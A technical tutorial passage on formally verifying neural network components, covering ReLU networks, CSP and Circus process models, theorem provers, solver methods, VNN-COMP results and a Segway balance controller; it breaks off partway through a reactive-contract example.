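# Formal verification of neural network components with process algebra and theorem provers

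## What it means to prove something about a neural network component

Formal verification means proving mathematically that hardware or software meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it for decades on processors, railway signalling and flight software. A newer branch deals with neural networks, particularly neural network components. A neural network component is a trained network with fixed weights that forms one part of a larger system. One example is the controller that keeps a two-wheeled robot upright.

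Testing a component means running it on many inputs and checking the results. But even two real-valued inputs have infinitely many combinations, and a network that did well on the first million can fail on the next one. A proof covers every input in the stated range. However, a proof is always about a model of the network, and somebody has to choose that model.

Process algebra models a system as parts that exchange messages and provides laws for reasoning about how the parts combine. In an interactive theorem prover, people state and prove theorems, and the program checks each step. They represent the network as an ordinary mathematical function. Work in both traditions also uses neural network solvers, which automatically decide or bound what a network can output.

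### Weighted sums and ReLU

For Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, a network is a function from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$: a list of $n$ numbers goes in and a list of $m$ numbers comes out. A feedforward network arranges its nodes in layers. Each node multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function $f$ to the total:

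$$a = f\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

Training chooses the weights and biases. Once training stops, what remains is arithmetic.

The activation function here is ReLU, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at zero. So if you fix, for every node, whether its sum is positive or negative, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A ReLU network is made up of many such formulas, each covering a different region of the input space, and most of the difficulty of verifying the network comes from how many there are.

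The smallest network worth having as an example takes two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and has one hidden node and one output node:

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = \max(0,\; 1 - h)$$

For the input (0.8, 0.3), $h = \max(0, 0.5) = 0.5$ and $y = \max(0, 0.5) = 0.5$.

We can prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. Since $h$ is the larger of 0 and another value, $h \ge 0$, and hence $1 - h \le 1$. The output $y$ is the larger of 0 and $1 - h$, neither of which exceeds 1, so $y$ doesn't either.

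That argument doesn't depend on the range of the inputs or the weights inside $h$, so it holds unchanged if an entire second network replaces $x_1 - x_2$.

### One network, one system, or all networks

The claim $y \le 1$ is about one network's outputs. All such claims have the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition." Local robustness, a very common property in this field, also has this form. It means that every image within a small distance of a given image gets the same label.

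A claim about the surrounding system is harder, because the network's outputs come back to it as inputs. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use the example of a car on a straight road in a cross-wind, steered by a network that reads a noisy position sensor. The theorem they want is that if the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. "Never" means for unlimited time. They write the system as $\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{S}(\mathcal{N}))$, with $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{S}$ for the conventional software around it and $\mathcal{W}$ for the physical world, and they split the safety property $\Phi$ in two:

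$$\psi(\mathcal{N}) \;\wedge\; \forall f.\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{S}(f)))$$

Here $\psi$ is a condition on the network alone. The left half is a claim about one network's outputs. The right half is the claim that any controller $f$ that meets $\psi$ keeps the car on the road, and this claim doesn't involve the network's weights. Choosing $\psi$ is delicate because it must be weak enough for the trained network to satisfy but strong enough to support the system proof.

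Other theorems concern a whole class of networks, or a way of training them. The hand proof above is a simple example, since it holds for every network with that last layer. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) prove a more substantial theorem in *TORCHLEAN*. They show that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how a network's result changes with each weight, gives the right derivative for every well-formed network graph in the fragment they support, provided each operation in it has a correct derivative rule. Checking networks one by one could never establish this, because there are infinitely many. The theorem does not establish whether a particular controller steers a car safely.

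### The network as a process

Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) is an algebra for combining processes, and a few of its operators are enough to describe a network. A process describes which events part of a system can engage in, and in what order. An event is atomic and instantaneous, and is usually a value passing over a channel. For example, `out.0.5` is the value 0.5 passing over the channel `out`, and `{|out|}` is the set of all events on that channel.

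- `Skip` does nothing and terminates.
- Prefix, `e → P`: `start → Skip` performs the event `start` and then terminates.
- Input, `c?x → P`: `in1?a → Skip` accepts any value on `in1` and calls it `a`.
- Output, `c!v → P`: `out!0.5 → Skip` offers the event `out.0.5` and no other.
- Sequence, `P ; Q`: `(in1?a → Skip) ; (in2?b → Skip)` takes one input and, when that has terminated, the other.
- Parallel composition, `P |[cs]| Q`: in `(mid!0.5 → Skip) |[{|mid|}]| (mid?v → Skip)` the two sides must perform `mid.0.5` together, and `v` becomes 0.5.
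- Interleaving, `P ||| Q`: `(in1?a → Skip) ||| (in2?b → Skip)` takes the two inputs in either order.
- Hiding, `P \ cs`: an observer of `(mid!0.5 → out!0.5 → Skip) \ {|mid|}` sees only `out.0.5`.
- Exception, `P Θ{end} Q`: `Net Θ{end} Skip` behaves as `Net` until the event `end` occurs, and then terminates.

With these the example network becomes two processes and a wrapper:

```
First  = in1?a → in2?b → mid!max(0, a − b) → Skip
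Second = mid?v → out!max(0, 1 − v) → Skip
Net    = (First |[{|mid|}]| Second) \ {|mid|}
```

The trace of a process is the sequence of visible events it has performed so far. On the input (0.8, 0.3), `Net` ends with the trace ⟨in1.0.8, in2.0.3, out.0.5⟩. The hidden event `mid.0.5` also happened but does not appear in the trace.

Traces alone cannot detect a process that takes its inputs and then freezes, because it never produces a wrong trace. CSP therefore also records refusals, the events that a process cannot perform next. After its two inputs, `Net` refuses everything except `out.0.5`. The frozen process refuses that event too, so its refusals distinguish it from `Net`.

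Requirements can also be written as processes. For example, a specification might accept two inputs between 0 and 1 and then output some value between 0 and 1, without fixing which. An implementation refines a specification when the specification allows all of the implementation's behaviours, including its refusals. `Net` refines this specification because its output always lies between 0 and 1. People also describe refinement as the removal of nondeterminism, because the implementation settles a choice that the specification left open. Composition preserves refinement, so replacing one part of a system with a refinement of that part produces a system that refines the original.

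The process view is attractive for robotics because it can describe a neural network and the rest of the robot in the same notation. Attala and colleagues at the University of York already had a language that gives a robot's sensors, motors and conventional controllers a meaning in CSP, so a network modelled in CSP can be combined with them directly. A model checker explores every state a process can reach, so it needs finitely many states, but a channel that carries real numbers has infinitely many events. The York team therefore had to restrict their network to a discrete set of values before a model checker could compare it with the controller it replaced, and they used theorem proving for real numbers. Plain refinement is also too strict for a network that only approximates a formula, so they use conformance, a version of refinement that allows output values to differ by up to a tolerance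 ε.

### The network as a definition in logic

In a theorem prover, the example network can be defined in one line as $\mathrm{net}(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2))$. The definition has no channels and no order of events. The claim that $\mathrm{net}(x_1, x_2) \le 1$ for all real $x_1$ and $x_2$ is an ordinary theorem, and its proof can use anything in the prover's library about real numbers, limits or derivatives.

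In rough outline, the user enters the statement, and the prover shows it as an open goal. The user then unfolds the definition of `net`, which leaves $\max(0, 1 - h) \le 1$, where $h$ stands for the inner ReLU. A maximum is at most 1 when both its arguments are, and applying the library lemma for this fact splits the goal into $0 \le 1$ and $1 - h \le 1$. An arithmetic procedure proves the first immediately. For the second it needs $h \ge 0$, which the user has to supply, either directly or by pointing to the lemma it comes from.

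In provers such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and Lean, each of these commands is a way to construct a formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it. The procedures that search for proofs can be large, complex and buggy. A bug there may waste the user's time, but it can't produce a false theorem, since the kernel rejects the bad step. People supply the definitions, the intermediate lemmas and, for a claim about unlimited time, an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Once someone has found an invariant for the car, a single proof by induction covers all future moments.

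A kernel cannot check whether the definition matches the network inside the device. George and colleagues list ways it may not. The file format that carries a network from the training software to the verifier can change the network's meaning, or the deployed code can pad images differently. Rounding can also cause a mismatch, because proofs are usually about real numbers and processors use floating point. George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who used numerical error to refute robustness claims. So the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a proved statement to hold of the running system, is always larger than the kernel.

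### How a solver finds the proof by itself

A neural network solver needs no hints from its user, who supplies only the network, an input region and a condition on the output. The tool then looks for a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds. Daggitt and colleagues sort these tools into those that solve constraints, such as Marabou, and those that compute bounds. The example network is small enough to work through both methods by hand.

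A constraint solver checks whether any input gives $y > 1$. Each ReLU is either active (it outputs its sum) or inactive (it outputs zero), so the solver can split the problem into cases that involve only linear inequalities.

1. If the output ReLU is inactive, $y = 0$, which is not above 1.
2. If the output ReLU is active and the hidden one inactive, $h = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is not above 1 either.
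3. If both are active, $y = 1 - x_1 + x_2$. For this to exceed 1, $x_2$ must be larger than $x_1$, but the hidden ReLU is active only when $x_1 \ge x_2$. Contradiction.

Proving a property of a neural network component means showing that it has no counterexample. This is difficult because each ReLU can be active or inactive, so $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. For 300 ReLUs, that limit is a 91-digit number.

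Bound propagation proves the property in one pass through the network, without considering the cases separately. With both inputs in [0, 1], $x_1 - x_2$ lies in [−1, 1], so $h$ lies in [0, 1], and so do $1 - h$ and $y$.

Intervals can fail to prove a true claim, such as $y + x_1 \ge 1$. They give only $y + x_1 \ge 0$ because they don't track how $y$ depends on $x_1$. A tighter method uses linear bounds instead. On [−1, 1] the ReLU curve lies on or below the line $(z + 1)/2$, so $h \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and therefore $y + x_1 \ge (1 + x_1 + x_2)/2$. This raises the lower bound to ½, which is still not enough. Splitting into cases on the hidden ReLU alone proves the claim, because $y + x_1$ equals $1 + x_2$ when the ReLU is active and $1 + x_1$ when it is inactive, and both are at least 1.

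Bounding first and splitting only where the bound is too loose is called branch and bound. It is as fast as bound propagation on the easy parts of a problem, and with unlimited time it can still reach an exact answer.

### What solvers can handle in 2026

The best evidence of how much can be proved about neural networks comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly neural network verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover thirteen ranked tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses GPU-based linear bound propagation inside branch and bound. In the main track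 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Most that one tool settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, quadrotor control | 275 | stability of the controlled system inside a region | 80 of 80 |
| cersyve, control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | a safety certificate holds throughout a bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | limits on turn advisories in stated encounters | 186 of 186 |
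| Collins RUL, wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | robustness, monotonicity, output range | 62 of 62 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | same label after small changes to the image | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | same label after changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 of 18 |

The progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. When researchers first published its properties, checking them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

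Difficulty depends on the choice of problems at least as much as on network size, so the table doesn't show that networks with 138 million parameters are now easy to verify. One benchmark consists of 60 robustness problems on image classifiers, chosen so that α,β-CROWN had already failed on a good share of them or taken minutes to solve them. The best tool solved 38. On 45 problems about binarised networks for traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples for 36 and proved none of the others.

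Not every verdict is trustworthy, either. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they penalise a tool for calling a property true only if someone produces a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, collected 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and even the winner collected one. ACT, tenth in the main track, reported that all 200 robustness properties of two small vision transformers hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove 123. The designers of that benchmark had already removed most images with counterexamples, so we can't tell from the scores whether ACT's result reflects a real advance or a bug. ACT did have ten penalties on other benchmarks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written by an AI coding assistant over two months at its developers' direction, and it finished without a penalty. That is impressive, but it is hardly a reason to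 rely on a solver's unchecked verdicts in a safety case. In the longer term, the organisers want to require a certificate with each claim that a property holds, so that a simpler program can check it.

Rounding also causes trouble, because most of the algorithms assume exact real arithmetic while the organisers check counterexamples by running the network in floating point. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, it can't overturn another tool's proof.

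### Expressiveness and automation

Each of these problems specifies a region of inputs and a condition on outputs, and benchmark designers work hard to fit their questions into this form. A group working on power grids needed sines and cosines in its requirement, but the specification format had none, so the group built the equations into the network. The cersyve designers did the same with the dynamics of the systems under control. The new version of the format, introduced in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and properties that relate several networks, but it still describes fixed networks. Tools that combine a solver with a simulation of the physical system can prove some claims about the whole system, but not the car theorem. Daggitt and colleagues point out that these tools' guarantees usually cover only a bounded period, and that the tools slow down badly as the system or the period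 grows.

One can state the car theorem in a theorem prover, as well as theorems about all networks, but a person has to find the invariant and the lemmas. In CSP, one can describe what a controller may do and in which order, along with the rest of the robot, but automatic checking no longer works once the values are real numbers. Greater expressiveness (the range of systems and properties that a method can express) seems to mean less automation (the share of a proof that a machine finds without human work). One can judge how strict that trade-off is only case by case, by asking how much of the system and its requirement the method could express and how much of the proof people had to find.

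## A ReLU network written as communicating processes

In the process `Net` above, each of the two parts computes a whole formula in one step. The York model of a network is much finer-grained and makes every multiplication by a weight a separate event. Attala and colleagues published the model in 2023 in plain CSP. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of it in Circus, which adds state and rich data types to CSP. Both versions cover trained, fully connected feedforward ReLU networks with any number of layers of any size. The definitions below follow the 2025 version.

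### Edges, collators and nodes

Two channels, `layerRes` and `nodeOut`, carry all the values. The event `layerRes.l.n.v` means that node n of layer l has produced the value v. Layer 0 stands for the inputs, so `layerRes.0.2.0.3` means that the second input has the value 0.3. The `layerRes` events of the last layer are the network's outputs. The event `nodeOut.l.n.i.v` is internal to node n of layer l and carries the value v of its i-th weighted input.

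The smallest process is an edge. Edge i of a node reads the i-th output of the previous layer, multiplies it by the weight for that connection and passes on the product:

```
Edge(l,n,i) = layerRes.(l−1).i?x → nodeOut.l.n.i!(x * weights(l)(n)(i)) → Skip
```

A collator sums the products, adds the bias and applies ReLU. Its definition needs two more operators. `P □ Q` offers the first events of both processes and continues as the process whose event occurs, and `(c) & P` makes `P` available only if the condition `c` holds.

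```
Collator(l,n,i,total) =
    (i > 0) & nodeOut.l.n.(layerInput(l) − i + 1)?p → Collator(l, n, i − 1, total + p)
  □ (i = 0) & layerRes.l.n!relu(total + biases(l)(n)) → Skip
```

Here i is the number of products still to come, and `layerInput(l)` is the number of inputs to each node in layer l. A node with two inputs starts its collator with i = 2 and a total of 0. The collator reads product 1, then product 2. At that point i is 0, so it can only output the result.

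A node runs its edges one after another, in parallel with its collator, and hides the products. With k for the number of inputs:

```
Node(l,n,k) = ((Edge(l,n,1) ; … ; Edge(l,n,k)) |[{|nodeOut.l.n|}]| Collator(l,n,k,0))
              \ {|nodeOut.l.n|}
```

Nodes in parallel form a layer. They synchronise on the outputs of the previous layer, and since CSP lets any number of processes share an event, a single event such as `layerRes.0.1.0.8` reaches every node of layer 1 at once. Neighbouring layers also run in parallel and share the `layerRes` events between them, so a layer's output is the next layer's input in the same instant. When the output layer has finished, the whole network starts again:

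```
ANN = (HiddenLayers |[{|layerRes.(layerNo − 1)|}]| OutputLayer) ; ANN
```

Every network uses the same definitions of edge, collator, node and hidden layer. To model a new network, an engineer supplies its sizes, weights and biases, either in the model or in a parameter file.

In the 2023 paper, the edge reads `layerRes.(l−1).n`, where n is the number of the node the edge belongs to, instead of `layerRes.(l−1).i`. This is almost certainly a misprint, because taken literally it would make both edges of a two-input node read the same input and leave the other unread. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock use the index i in their slides for *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (2024).

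The 2023 edges are also interleaved rather than sequential, so they can take their inputs in any order, and the 2023 collator collects the products from last to first. With sequential edges, that collator would deadlock, because edge 1 would be offering product 1 while the collator waited for product 2. The 2025 collator avoids this by using the index `layerInput(l) − i + 1`, which makes it count upwards.

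### The example network, event by event

In the example network, the hidden node $h = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0, and the output node $y = \max(0, 1 - h)$ has weight −1 and bias 1. With these numbers filled in and the collators written out, the processes are:

```
Edge(1,1,1) = layerRes.0.1?x → nodeOut.1.1.1!(x * 1) → Skip
Edge(1,1,2) = layerRes.0.2?x → nodeOut.1.1.2!(x * −1) → Skip
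Coll1       = nodeOut.1.1.1?p → nodeOut.1.1.2?q → layerRes.1.1!max(0, p + q + 0) → Skip
Node1       = ((Edge(1,1,1) ; Edge(1,1,2)) |[{|nodeOut.1.1|}]| Coll1) \ {|nodeOut.1.1|}

Edge(2,1,1) = layerRes.1.1?x → nodeOut.2.1.1!(x * −1) → Skip
Coll2       = nodeOut.2.1.1?p → layerRes.2.1!max(0, p + 1) → Skip
Node2       = (Edge(2,1,1) |[{|nodeOut.2.1|}]| Coll2) \ {|nodeOut.2.1|}

ANN         = (Node1 |[{|layerRes.1|}]| Node2) ; ANN
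```

For the input (0.8, 0.3), and with nothing hidden yet, one round consists of seven events:

```
layerRes.0.1.0.8       x1 arrives
nodeOut.1.1.1.0.8      0.8 × 1
layerRes.0.2.0.3       x2 arrives
nodeOut.1.1.2.−0.3     0.3 × −1
layerRes.1.1.0.5       max(0, 0.8 − 0.3 + 0)
nodeOut.2.1.1.−0.5     0.5 × −1
layerRes.2.1.0.5       max(0, −0.5 + 1)
```

The nodes hide the three `nodeOut` events. Hiding `layerRes.1` as well removes the hidden node's result and leaves ⟨layerRes.0.1.0.8, layerRes.0.2.0.3, layerRes.2.1.0.5⟩. Renaming the inputs to `in1` and `in2` and the output to `out` gives ⟨in1.0.8, in2.0.3, out.0.5⟩, the trace of `Net`.

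A round always has one event for each input, each weight and each node. That is seven events in this example, but it would be over 13,000 for one of the ACAS Xu networks. The network in the York team's robot has the same shape as the example, with two inputs, one hidden node and one output.

### Why the internal order does not matter

In the example, the events can occur in only one order, but larger networks allow many more. In a layer of ten nodes, once the first input arrives, ten edges each have a product to pass on, and they can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. If the output depended on the order, the same input could give different outputs, and the model would not correctly describe a trained network.

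Attala and colleagues answer that the model is deterministic and that hiding the internal events introduces no nondeterminism. In CSP, a process is deterministic if no trace can leave it able to accept an event on one occasion and refuse the same event on another. Hiding can easily destroy this property. The process

```
(a → out!0 → Skip) □ (b → out!1 → Skip)
```

is deterministic, because whoever interacts with it picks `a` or `b` and knows which output will follow. With `a` and `b` hidden, the process makes the choice internally, and an observer sees sometimes 0 and sometimes 1.

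The network has no choice of this kind. A collator contains a `□`, but its two conditions, i > 0 and i = 0, are never true together. When two internal events are both possible, such as the products of two different nodes, performing one leaves the other available with the same value, so the network reaches the same state in either order. According to the slides' equivalent dataflow argument, each node is a buffer that takes in its inputs, transforms them and passes on the result, and this architecture rules out deadlock and endless internal activity.

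Inputs stay visible, so their order needs separate treatment. Attala and colleagues consider a wrapper process that accepts the inputs in any order and feeds them to the network in a fixed order. The wrapper changes neither the output values nor the network's readiness to produce them.

Two things follow. An implementation may compute the nodes of a layer in parallel, as graphics processors do, without any change in what the rest of the robot can observe. And anyone who wants to prove something about the network may replace the parallel model with a sequential one. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, a doctoral thesis, defines such a process. It takes the inputs in order, stores them, and then goes through the layers node by node. For the example network it amounts to

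```
layerRes.0.1?a → layerRes.0.2?b →
layerRes.1.1!max(0, a − b) →
layerRes.2.1!max(0, 1 − max(0, a − b)) → Skip
```

The output node now computes its value directly from the stored inputs instead of waiting for a message from the hidden node. It uses a recursive function that describes the network up to the output node.

Attala established determinism and the irrelevance of input order with FDR, a model checker for CSP. Attala also used FDR to show that the sequential process is equivalent to the parallel one, once an extra process puts the parallel one's events in a fixed order. That check was run for a variety of input and layer sizes, so it covers only those sizes and the finite sets of values used in them. For all other networks, including those with real-valued weights, the argument is informal but strong. No process in the model ever chooses its next step by testing a value, since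 the conditions in the collator depend only on the counter i, and ReLU appears inside an output expression. Different weights therefore change the numbers in the events but not the orders in which the events can occur.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic. In floating point, the order of addition can affect the last digit. In double precision, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. The collator in the model always adds in the same order, but parallel hardware may not, so two correct implementations can give slightly different results.

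### The network inside a robot model

The other half of the York work is RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *RoboChart* (2019) that roboticists commonly design controllers by drawing state machines that have no precise meaning and only a loose connection to the simulation and the final code. RoboChart diagrams look similar, but each has an exact meaning in CSP. A module describes all of a robot's software. It contains a robotic platform, which lists the variables, events and operations that the hardware offers, and one or more controllers, whose behaviour is defined by state machines. The RoboTool plug-ins turn every state machine and controller into a process, add processes that store the variables, and compose them all in parallel.

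Attala and colleagues added a new kind of controller whose behaviour comes from a network. Their example is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. The platform reports the robot's tilt angle, rate of turn and wheel speeds, and offers operations that set the two motor speeds. A state machine, BalanceSTM, runs the control cycle. It sends the current angle error and a second value, `adiff`, to a component, AnglePID, which multiplies each by a constant, adds the results and sends back a correction. In the new version, a network, AnglePIDANN, replaces AnglePID and has the same three events.

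Renaming its events connects the network to the other processes. The operator `P[[c ← d]]` renames event `c` of process `P` to `d`, and two parallel processes can synchronise on an event only if it has the same name in both. So the first input, `layerRes.0.1`, becomes `anewError.in`, the second, `layerRes.0.2`, becomes `adiff.in`, and the output, `layerRes.2.1`, becomes `angleOutputE.out`.

RoboTool checks that the diagram fits the network. For instance, a controller must have either one event for each input and output or exactly two events, one carrying the vector of all inputs and the other the vector of all outputs.

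Renaming alone is not quite enough, because training usually works on rescaled numbers. Engineers map each input from its natural range to a common one, such as 0 to 1, and map the output back again. This is normalisation. The 2023 semantics left it out, so an error in the scaling code would have been outside the model. The 2025 version includes a process called the interpreter. For the example network it would be:

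```
Interpreter = ( (in1?a → layerRes.0.1!normIn(1,a) → Skip)
            ||| (in2?b → layerRes.0.2!normIn(2,b) → Skip) ) ;
              (layerRes.2.1?y → out!denormOut(1,y) → Skip) ; Interpreter
```

Suppose the first sensor reads from −30 to 30, the second from −10 to 10, and the motor takes 0 to 12 volts. The usual linear scaling maps a reading $v$ in the range $[a, b]$ to $(v - a)/(b - a)$. Readings of 18 and −4 then become 48/60 = 0.8 and 6/20 = 0.3, the network computes 0.5, and the interpreter converts this to 6 volts. The externally visible trace is ⟨in1.18, in2.−4, out.6⟩. RoboTool requires the upper end of every range to be strictly greater than the lower end, which also prevents division by zero in this formula.

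The interpreter also serves as the wrapper in the determinism argument. If the second reading arrives before the first, the interpreter accepts it and holds it until the network has taken the first.

The network never stops of its own accord. It stops when the other controllers do, and for this the 2025 version uses the interrupt operator: `P △ Q` behaves as `P` until the first event of `Q` occurs, and then continues as `Q`. The complete process for the example is

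```
((Interpreter |[{|layerRes.0, layerRes.2|}]| ANN) \ {|layerRes|}) △ (terminate → Skip)
```

In 2023, Attala and colleagues used the exception operator and an event called `end`. The brackets in their definition put the exception inside the loop, so if we read it literally, the network would begin a new round after `end`. The 2025 definition avoids this problem by wrapping the interrupt around the whole loop. The thesis's Java and Isabelle work would not have revealed the problem, since both deal only with robots that run forever.

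In 2023 the team wrote the network's semantics by hand. RoboTool now generates the Circus text from ten rules, in a form that the theorem prover Isabelle accepts. The 2025 paper by Attala and colleagues describes one further translation, into the logical form used in proofs, as still in progress.

### Checks with FDR and in Java

A semantics can be wrong, as the misprinted index shows. Attala and colleagues tested theirs in two ways.

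FDR showed that AnglePIDANN and AnglePID, the state machine it replaces, refine each other, so the two have exactly the same behaviours. The check used a version of the network restricted to a discrete set of values. This matters because a neural network normally only approximates a formula, so exact agreement would otherwise be surprising. In the thesis's worked example of such a restricted network, every weight is 1 and every bias is 0. For non-negative inputs, that network adds its two inputs, as AnglePID does when both of its constants are 1. If the check used similar values, we should expect exact agreement. The result supports the claim that the events occur in the right order and that the network process fits in AnglePID's place, but it doesn't show how closely a trained network follows the original controller.

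FDR can't do the same for the real network, whose channels have infinitely many events. Rounding to two decimals leaves 101 values between 0 and 1. Two inputs then have 10,201 combinations, which is manageable, but five inputs have more than ten billion. Multiplication also adds decimals. An input of 0.83 times a weight of 0.37 is 0.3071, so the products need four decimals, and the next layer's products need six. Rounding at every node would keep the set of values small, but then FDR would be checking a different network. There are finitely many floating-point numbers, but with 64 bits there are nearly $2^{64}$, too many for any program to go through.

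A theorem prover doesn't enumerate values, so in the Isabelle encoding of Circus a channel can have the type `real`, and a proof can treat its value as an unknown, as in the hand proof of $y \le 1$. This is the main reason for the move from CSP to Circus.

For the second test, Attala implemented the processes in Java with JCSP, a library in which each process is an object and each channel has a writing end and a reading end. The simulation used double-precision numbers, so it could run the network without discretising it. Unlike in CSP, a JCSP event can involve only two processes, but a node's output has to reach every node in the next layer. Attala therefore made each collator write its result once for every reader. To justify this, Attala modelled both schemes in CSP, with three writers and three readers, and used FDR to show that they are equivalent.

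Attala then rewrote the network in C++ and Python and ran all three programs on 30,000 test inputs spread evenly over the normalised range. Their outputs never differed by more than $10^{-6}$, which Attala attributes to the C++ version's single-precision numbers and to differences between compilers. This is good evidence that the version built from edges and collators computes the same function as an ordinary implementation, at least for a network with two nodes. The evidence is limited because it comes from tests rather than a proof, and because the same person wrote all three programs.

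### Why not just use a function?

A feedforward network is only a function, as the determinism argument confirms, and the definition of the sequential process already contains that function. It is therefore reasonable to object that describing the network as processes adds nothing.

The reply of the York team is that the network has to work with software that is not a function. Suppose a programmer gets the order of messages wrong, so that the rest of the robot sends one reading and waits for an answer before it sends the other:

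```
Robot = in1!0.8 → out?v → in2!0.3 → Skip
```

In parallel with `Net`, synchronised on all three channels, this performs `in1.0.8` and then stops, because `Robot` will only accept `out` and `Net` will only accept `in2`. The formula $\max(0, 1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2))$ is correct, and reasoning about it would not reveal the problem, because a function has no state in which it has received one argument and not the other. In CSP this is an ordinary deadlock, which FDR can find automatically. Two or three values per channel are enough, since the deadlock doesn't depend on the numbers.

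I think this reply succeeds, but it justifies less than the York model contains. The process

```
in1?a → in2?b → out!net(a, b) → Skip
```

would deadlock with `Robot` in just the same way, and it has no edges or collators in it. To combine a network with the rest of a robot, one process for the whole network is enough.

The finer model has to be justified on other grounds, such as its link to parallel implementations, where the nodes run at the same time. The same style might also extend to other kinds of network. Attala and colleagues expect convolutional networks to need only minor changes and recurrent ones, which have memory, to need more, though so far they have given a semantics only for ReLU layers. A function from current inputs to outputs would not be enough to model neurons that fire over time. But for a feedforward controller, the fine structure matters little once the determinism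 argument has been made. In the Segway proof, the conditions that Isabelle or a neural network solver has to check concern only the function that the network computes.

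## Proving that a network can replace a Segway's balance controller

AnglePID, the controller that the York team replaced, computes its correction from the robot's angle error $x_1$ and its rate of turn $x_2$ with the formula

$$F(x_1, x_2) = P x_1 + D x_2$$

with constants $P$ and $D$ that an engineer has tuned. A full PID controller, a very common design in industry, adds three terms: one proportional to the error, one for the error accumulated over time (the integral) and one for its rate of change (the derivative). AnglePID has no integral term in spite of its name, and it gets the rate of change directly from a gyroscope. It therefore has nothing to remember from one cycle to the next.

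RoboStar, the robotics software group at York, built the model for a real robot, an Osoyoo Segway. One of the model's four versions contains the network. In the model, the state machine BalanceSTM adds AnglePID's output to the output of a speed controller, then adds a rotation controller's output for one wheel and subtracts it for the other. If the robot has tilted too far to recover, BalanceSTM stops both motors.

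In the thesis, Attala gives the trained weights of the replacement, AnglePIDANN:

$$h = \max(0,\; 1.22838\,x_1 + 0.132874\,x_2 + 0.125424), \qquad y = \max(0,\; 0.744636\,h - 0.107753)$$

With both inputs normalised to lie between 0 and 1, the hidden sum is always positive, so the hidden ReLU never switches off. Substituting it into the second formula gives

$$y = \max(0,\; 0.9147\,x_1 + 0.0989\,x_2 - 0.0144)$$

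The output ReLU is inactive only in a small triangle next to (0, 0), which covers about 0.1% of the input square. Everywhere else, the network computes a linear formula like $F$ with a small offset. There is no practical reason to use a network in place of two multiplications and an addition, but the example is a useful test case because readers can check every step of the method by hand.

The examples below use $F = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, whose coefficients are round numbers close to the trained weights rather than the robot's actual constants. At (0.5, 0.5), this controller returns 0.5 and the network returns 0.4925.

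### A process as a predicate

To compare the two controllers in a theorem prover, the York team had to express CSP's notion of behaviour in logic. They used Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), a framework by Tony Hoare and He Jifeng that describes a program by a predicate on what can be observed before and after it runs. For example, the assignment `x := x + 1` becomes the predicate $x' = x + 1$, where $x'$ is the value of `x` afterwards. A specification is also a predicate, such as $x' > x$, and the assignment refines it because $x' = x + 1$ implies $x' > x$. Refinement in UTP is therefore logical implication, which theorem provers are designed to prove.

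Before-and-after values are not enough for a process, because a controller that runs forever is mostly waiting for its next message. Reactive contracts are a UTP theory for such programs. They add the variable $tt$, the trace since the process started, and $ref'$, the set of events that it currently refuses. A contract has three parts:

$$[\; P_1 \;\vdash\; P_2 \;\mid\; P_3 \;]$$

- The precondition $P_1$ states when the process is safe from divergence, meaning endless internal activity.
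- The pericondition $P_2$ describes the states in which the process waits, in terms of the trace so far and the refusals.
- The postcondition $P_3$ describes the final trace, and the final values of any variables, when the process terminates.

With the short channel names used earlier, the contract for one cycle of AnglePID is:

```
precondition    true
pericondition   tt = ⟨⟩                  and in1.x1 is not refused
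             or tt = ⟨in1.x1⟩            and in2.x2 is not refused
             or tt = ⟨in1.x1, in2.x2⟩    and out.F(x1,x2) is not refused
postcondition   tt = ⟨in1.x1, in2.x2, out.F(x1,x2)⟩
```

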